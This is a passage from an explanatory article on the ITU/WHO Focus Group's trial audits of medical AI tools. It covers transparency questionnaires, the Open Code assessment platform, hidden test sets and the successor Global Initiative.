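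The distortions were a poor match for medicine. They included frost, which does not occur on blood smears, but not realistic changes such as cells altering as a sample ages, which nobody could yet simulate. Oala and colleagues report that they did not test generalization, meaning whether a model still works on data from elsewhere, and could not check data quality because they lacked the raw images. The audit also did not assess whether any of the three tools helps patients.

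### Developers among the authors

The 2021 editorial described an independent body as the auditor, but the first trial audits were much less independent. The team chose its three models from a call for participation, partly because their owners could share a model and test data. Arun Shroff of Xtend.AI, Ferath Kherif of Lausanne University Hospital and Christian Matek of the Munich team co-authored the paper that reported the weaknesses of their own models. Their involvement might explain some of the paper's kinder sentences, such as the one on the leukaemia model's robustness, though a simple mistake is just as possible.

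A trial audit, however, tests the procedure and doesn't certify the model. No hospital was going to buy the Alzheimer's model on the strength of this paper, and close contact with the developers helped the auditors learn what their methods could and could not do. The paper also included many details that the developers were unlikely to welcome. ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022), a playbook for a second round, also treats trial audits as a way to practise working across disciplines and to refine the process and the software. It provides for separate audit teams of four to eight people and an advisory group to review their work. Its preliminary roster lists Matek, a developer from the first round, among the technical experts, making him a prospective auditor in the second.

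This reply is convincing on co-authorship but less so on the choice of models. If only willing owners take part, the procedure is never tested on owners who have reasons to withhold information, and many owners of the commercial products it is meant for will have such reasons.

### Three commercial tools and their secrets

Several of the same people, including Oala, later tried a questionnaire on companies. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022) describes a 78-question form followed by a video call of up to an hour. Six respondents answered an open call that ran from May to September 2021. The team dropped three of them: one tool had no prediction target, one did not learn from data, and the third respondent gave up because the form did not suit a combination of several models.

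The three remaining tools were a large German company's model for detecting one type of cancer in tissue images, a small Indian company's model for checking the position of breathing and feeding tubes on X-rays, and a small German company's X-ray model for cancer screening, which was the only one of the three on the market.

Two assessors gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether it provided none, some or all of the information requested. They scored 67 questions for transparency. For trustworthiness, they used 42 of these questions and checked whether each answer met a requirement from ethical guidelines, for example that the makers had considered potential harm.

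| Tool | Transparency | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue images | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Tube placement | 67.2% | 52.4% |
| Cancer screening | 67.2% | 64.3% |

The scores in the two columns are related by design, because a question that counted towards both got the same points in each. The trustworthiness score is therefore largely the transparency score over a narrower set of questions.

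An answer of "not able to disclose" scored zero, as did "don't know" and "no". Fehr and colleagues call the zero for non-disclosure a conservative choice. It is easy to defend, because an outsider learns nothing from such an answer and a company could otherwise earn points by keeping everything secret. But a company that admitted it had followed no ethical guidelines got the same transparency mark as one that refused to say, and an undisclosed validation result scored the same as a test that was never run.

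The scores also do not measure whether a tool works. The assessors did not run any of the models and could not verify the answers, so a company could score well by fully documenting a mediocre product. Two tools could also get the same score for different reasons. The tube model and the screening model both scored 67.2%, but the Indian company earned 92% of the points on how its model was built and was willing to share its source code, while the German company earned 46% of those points and did better on validation.

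The calls brought out information that was missing from the form. The Indian company had listed no caveats on the form, but on the call its data scientist said that the tool should not be used for one of its output classes, where it performed poorly, or for children, on whom nobody had tested it.

Business secrecy was the main obstacle. The two German companies withheld details of their methods, data or results. Respondents said that describing their data would threaten their competitive advantage and that they would do so only for regulatory approval. Fehr and colleagues wondered whether outside audits might have to wait until a product is on the market and its patents are secure, but the maker of the screening tool still withheld information even though the tool was already on sale. The study could not publish the companies' answers, so readers cannot check the scores.

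If companies will show their files only to a regulator, an auditor without legal powers depends on their goodwill. This is a practical reason, apart from neutrality, for the government-appointed body proposed in the editorial. The body could see the data in confidence and publish only its findings.

### Scoring what the public can see

A later study, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024), worked without the companies' cooperation. It applied an adapted form of 55 questions to the public documents of 14 radiology products. All were in a medium-to-high risk class and had the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Seven products had no public information on their training data. Only one vendor had published anything about potential harm from a wrong output, and it considered that harm negligible.

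These scores do not show that companies became more secretive after 2022, because the questions had changed and this time nobody questioned the vendors. The scores depend heavily on whether a vendor had published a scientific paper. The ten products with papers scored at least 22.7%, and the four without scored at most 11.8%. Fehr and colleagues excluded papers behind a paywall and those without a co-author from the vendor, so an independent evaluation, arguably the best evidence a buyer could have, did not count towards a product's score. One person scored all the products, spending up to ten minutes on each vendor's website. Fehr and colleagues argue that few members of the public would search for longer.

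Others have since run similar checks with their own instruments. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, scored 71 AI products for vets in North America, where no federal rule requires approval before sale. The mean score was 6.4% across 25 items, and 45 products disclosed none. This scale was stricter, because an accuracy figure without supporting evidence counted as no disclosure. In US human medicine, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices did not report their study participants' demographics, and 91.3% reported no bias assessment.

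A 2026 review of products approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, records whether each item is present and deliberately calculates no total. This format is probably better for a buyer, who can see whether the missing item is the scanner type or the validation study.

In Europe, such items would naturally belong in Eudamed, the EU's public register of medical devices. The 2024 study found only four of its 14 products there, with no documentation of how their makers had designed or tested them. In May 2026, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* still described the register as incomplete and short of detail on validation.

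## From trial audits to an assessment platform

After a meeting in May 2020, the Focus Group started to build software that could test companies' products in private. A company that will not describe its data to an auditor might still agree to such a test. The group called the project the Open Code Initiative because anyone would be able to read and reuse the code. Marc Lecoultre of the Swiss company ML Lab led it, and grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, helped pay for it. According to ITU, more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals took part.

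ITU's *FG-AI4H Open Code Initiative (OCI)* describes two problems that the platform was meant to solve. The first, the "arbiter problem", is that companies do not want to share their data or models, so regulators cannot inspect either. ITU proposed that software could be a safe and neutral arbiter. One party would supply the model, another would supply the test cases, and both would see only the result.

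In the 2021 design, however, models and datasets both went into cloud storage that the project rented from Amazon, so an administrator with enough access could in principle reach both. A company would have to trust that administrator instead of a regulator or a rival, which may be easier if the administrator works for a UN agency. The developers later worked with the company Inpher on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while they stay encrypted. The Focus Group's GitHub page mentions this collaboration but gives no test results.

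The other problem is the cost of showing compliance again in each country, since each has its own rules for medical AI. ITU proposed to map the rules to automated tests. This would work well for some rules, such as the British accuracy standard for retinopathy screening, which would take a few lines of code. A rule that the manufacturer must have a sound risk management plan would be harder to automate, because someone has to read the plan. Countries also differ in their patients and equipment, so a developer may need new test data for each country as well as new thresholds. ITU's *Open Code Project Status Update* (2021) lists the functions planned for each part of the platform but does not include a library of national rules.

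### The building blocks

The planned assessment platform had six software packages for data acquisition, data storage, annotation, prediction, evaluation and reporting. The first two collect and store health data, along with records of patients' consent. Medical experts use the annotation package to label the data, for instance by grading a retinal photograph.

The prediction package loads a model, tracks its version and runs it on the test data. It can run several models on the same cases. The evaluation package compares the models' outputs with the right answers, and its planned tests cover bias, robustness, uncertainty and interpretation. It also contains the questionnaire. The reporting package turns all this into a document for regulators, doctors, patients and vendors.

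The developers soon merged acquisition with storage and prediction with evaluation, and added a core package for logins and other shared services. ITU's final report also lists a training package for federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own data.

Much of the evaluation package came from EvalAI, an open-source system for running AI competitions. EvalAI could already create benchmarks, accept models, queue them and score them. The Open Code team adapted its web pages, added the questionnaire, and planned to connect it to the data package. They chose Amazon's cloud because EvalAI ran there. Reusing EvalAI saved a great deal of work, and it is also why an audit on the platform is called a "challenge", with a host and participants. ITU distinguished its platform from competition sites by its attention to regulation and the needs of health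 services. In early 2021, the software differed from those sites mainly in the questionnaire and the planned links to the other packages.

### One audit on the platform

An audit begins when the host, normally a topic group, uploads a dataset, a configuration file and an evaluation script. The configuration file contains settings such as the number of test phases and which part of the data each phase uses. The evaluation script is a short Python program that calculates the scores. For a retinopathy model, it might calculate the false negative rate for each age group.

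To write the script, the auditors must settle details that a paper can leave vague. The first retinopathy audit produced two conflicting error rates for clean images, perhaps because the auditors treated "non-gradable" outputs differently in the two tests. A script must contain a rule for such outputs, and anyone with access to the code can look it up. But a mistake in the script will recur in every audit that uses it.

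The model's developer then fills in the questionnaire and submits the model as a Docker container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. A container would have made the leukaemia model easier to run despite its outdated software, but it would not have made the model compatible with newer explanation tools.

The platform puts the container in a queue, runs it on the test data and passes its outputs to the script. In a simpler alternative, the developer runs the model on their own computer and uploads a text file of predictions. The script compares this file with an annotation file of correct answers.

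Finally, the reporting package fetches the results and displays them as a web page. A basic report has the same three parts as the report card of the first trial audits. Users can also build a custom report from a longer menu that includes bias, robustness, patient safety and risk severity. According to the 2021 design, the developer can request a digitally signed PDF and decide whether to publish the results.

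A signature proves that the report came from the platform and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the questionnaire answers are true. Software can reject a form with an empty field, which might have caught the missing answer about excluded patients in the Alzheimer's audit, but it cannot check whether an answer is complete. If developers decide what to publish, the public reports will probably be more favorable than the full set.

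In January 2021 part of this sequence was still only planned. Slides from the Open Code Initiative show that the team had submitted the retinopathy model as a container but had not yet written its evaluation script or run a full benchmarking cycle. The sample retinopathy report in that month's status update therefore cannot have come from a complete run.

### What a hidden test set can establish

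The approved guidance kept the founders' idea of secret test data. According to ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), each use case would have its own undisclosed test set.

A set like this tests a model on cases that its developers could not have used to train or adjust it. That would have removed the main doubt about the retinopathy result, which is that the auditors may have tested the model on the developers' own validation images. It also makes comparisons fairer, because competing models are tested on the same cases.

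The test images stay fully secret only if the developer submits the model itself, in a container. A developer who uploads a file of predictions instead keeps the model but must first have the images, and could then study them or ask a specialist to grade them. Submitting a container means handing over the model, which the companies in the arbiter problem are reluctant to do.

The choice also limits which tests the platform can run. Predictions are enough to calculate error rates by age or sex, provided the annotation file includes those details. To test how a model performs on blurred images, the platform needs either the model itself or a developer willing to run it on the blurred copies too.

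A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a retinopathy model, each with a true accuracy of 89.5% and with independent errors. On a test set of 848 images, the best version would be expected to score about 91.5% through luck alone. Similar versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but a developer who sees a score after every attempt can gradually tune a model to the hidden images. A host can reduce this by limiting attempts, withholding scores or replacing the images.

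A hidden test set cannot answer some questions, however well the host guards the data. If the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, a good score does not show that the model works elsewhere. If specialists mislabelled some test images, the scores will be wrong, and outsiders cannot inspect the images to find out. The test also cannot show whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

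### The second round of trial audits

The Focus Group planned to try the platform in a much larger round of audits. ITU's playbook of February 2022 lists ten topic groups (eye disease, malaria, symptom assessment, psychiatry, snakebite, radiology, neurology, outbreaks, dentistry and falls) and a subgroup of the radiology group. Each would get its own audit team, which would follow nine steps:

1. Form the team and assign it to a use case, with software developers and advisers to support it.
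2. Choose the audit methods, drawing on existing guidelines such as CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI.
3. Divide the work between the life cycle of the data and that of the model.
4. Break both into smaller stages, from data collection to monitoring and version control.
5. Choose the technical, clinical, regulatory and ethical criteria for each stage.
6. Specify the requirements to check, including the measures that the Python script will calculate and the questions for the developers.
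7. Decide what counts as evidence of compliance and how to score it.
8. Write the audit report, with scores and a summary.
9. Decide how to improve the process and when to repeat the audit.

Most of the decisions come before the results, so the model's performance cannot influence them. This is an improvement on the leukaemia audit, in which the auditors ruled out some distortions only after the tests.

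The compliance scores are also new, since the first audits had no pass mark. Each team sets its own scoring rules under the playbook, so 80% from the malaria team may not mean the same as 80% from the dental team. The organisers deliberately allowed such differences. Teams could change the methods as long as they documented what they did, and a later review would compare the approaches and keep the best parts.

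A full team had eight members, two each from AI technology, clinical practice, regulation and ethics. If people were scarce, a team could have four members, one from each field. Eleven teams would need 88 people, or at least 44, unless some served on more than one team.

Each team had to produce a standardized audit report, a configuration file and evaluation script, and a scientific paper. The file and script were for a "persistent, automatic audit" on the platform, so that the developers could retest a model after every update without assembling a new team. This audit would cover only what a script can measure, and people would still need to make the clinical and ethical judgements. The team would post the paper as a preprint and submit it to the *Journal of Medical Systems* special issue or another venue.

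### What the teams delivered

The eye disease group is the best-documented case, and it did not reach a full audit. According to ITU's final report, the group drafted a checklist and started to set up a retinopathy benchmark. As practice, it registered on the platform, edited the configuration files, hosted a challenge based on text predictions and took part in it. It still had to test a containerised model on images and obtain an undisclosed test set. These two tasks would have addressed the arbiter problem. The project already had a retinopathy model in a container in January 2021.

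The malaria group had a benchmark with 1,182 annotated blood smear images, but ITU describes it as a standalone system whose platform was still under development.

The Focus Group's GitHub page lists nine groups that helped validate the platform during the trial audits: dermatology, eye disease, malaria, symptoms, psychology, snakebite, radiology, neurology and outbreaks. It does not specify which of them finished an audit. Compared with the playbook's plan, the list adds dermatology and leaves out the dental and falls groups. According to the page, the work also helped groups describe their datasets more clearly. This is plausible, given what developers said about the questionnaire in the first round, but it is the project's assessment of its own work.

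The number of audit papers that came out of the round is also uncertain. ITU's final report cites the 2021 editorial that announced the special issue, but no paper on a second-round audit. This is weak evidence because the report lists only eight references, and the special issue may well have published audits that the report doesn't cite.

The final report describes the software as a running platform with a "proof-of-concept", a demonstration that the idea can work rather than a service that regulators could rely on. Outsiders can read the code in aiaudit-org's public repository, *health-aiaudit-public*, but it has only one commit (a saved set of changes), so they cannot follow how the developers built it.

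By 2023 the project seemed to be putting more effort into data than into audits. ITU's *Report of the 18th meeting (Meeting R) of the Focus Group* (2023) records presentations on data sharing, annotation and reporting that March, but none on the evaluation package. The developers were planning to demonstrate federated learning with data centres in Lausanne, Berlin, Helsinki and Brazil. They expected the platform to be operational in time for the Focus Group's successor.

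### Two archived documents

The Focus Group planned DEL7.3, the technical manual for the audit step, and DEL7.5, the document on the assessment platform, but never approved them for publication. ITU's overview of September 2023 lists both as archived. The group did approve the general introduction to evaluation (DEL7), the specification for technical tests (DEL7.2) and the guidance on clinical evaluation (DEL7.4).

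ITU does not give a reason for archiving DEL7.5 or DEL7.3. DEL7.5 was last updated in May 2020, before the team had built the first version of the platform. DEL7.3 was updated in September 2022, but its purpose had become unclear. Different parts of the overview describe it as a reference on assessment methods, a guide to algorithmic bias and version 3.0 of the trial audit playbook.

ITU also considered making the Open Code software a deliverable, as a reference implementation that others could copy, but this did not go ahead. Work on the code continued anyway, so the status of the documents does not reflect the state of the software. An auditor following the procedure has approved guidance on regulation, clinical evaluation and test data, but only drafts and the 2020 paper for the Focus Group's own methods of testing bias, robustness and interpretability.

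### The Global Initiative

ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Focus Group's successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, in July 2023, about three months before the Focus Group closed. ITU called the Focus Group's benchmarking framework a "solid starting point" but said the work was "far from complete". The group had not dealt with large language models, because they became popular when it was about to close.

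The Open Code Initiative continued after the change, and ITU renamed it the Open Code Infrastructure. Oala and Lecoultre presented the successor's data working group at a meeting in Singapore in March 2025. In its report on the meeting, ITU (2025) states that the group was already using the Open Code platform to host benchmarking tools and share datasets securely. So at least part of the software was in use 18 months after the Focus Group closed. It is not clear from the report whether this included the audit site at health.aiaudit.org.

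The data group's main interest had moved to Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. The group wanted to index datasets while leaving them on their original servers, and later to test models across several health systems without moving the data. Unlike a central platform, this approach to the arbiter problem would not require hospitals to upload patient data, but companies would still need a way to run their models on a hospital's data without handing over the models. In March 2025 these tests were still a goal, and the group was relying on volunteers and in-kind contributions.

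The audit procedure has a less direct successor in a separate evaluation group, which said it was building on the Focus Group's framework and would produce checklists, study protocols and a toolkit for health ministries. It planned to look at cost, safety and effects in real use, and to try its methods in pilot evaluations. But it would not certify or evaluate particular products itself, so it is not the independent auditor that the 2021 editorial imagined. It also has to deal with language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, so a script that compares one output with one right answer does not suit them well.

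The topic groups could use other software. The malaria group told the Singapore meeting that it wanted to standardize its benchmarks on platforms such as Codabench, another open-source system for AI competitions.

ITU's account of the regulatory session contains no sign that any regulator had adopted the audit procedure or the platform. One participant described a draft certification process for medical AI in Qatar, and another described years of advocacy to get international guidelines into Malaysia's domestic system, but ITU does not link either effort to the trial audits. A regulator could have used the Focus Group's methods without reporting it in Singapore, or adopted them since.
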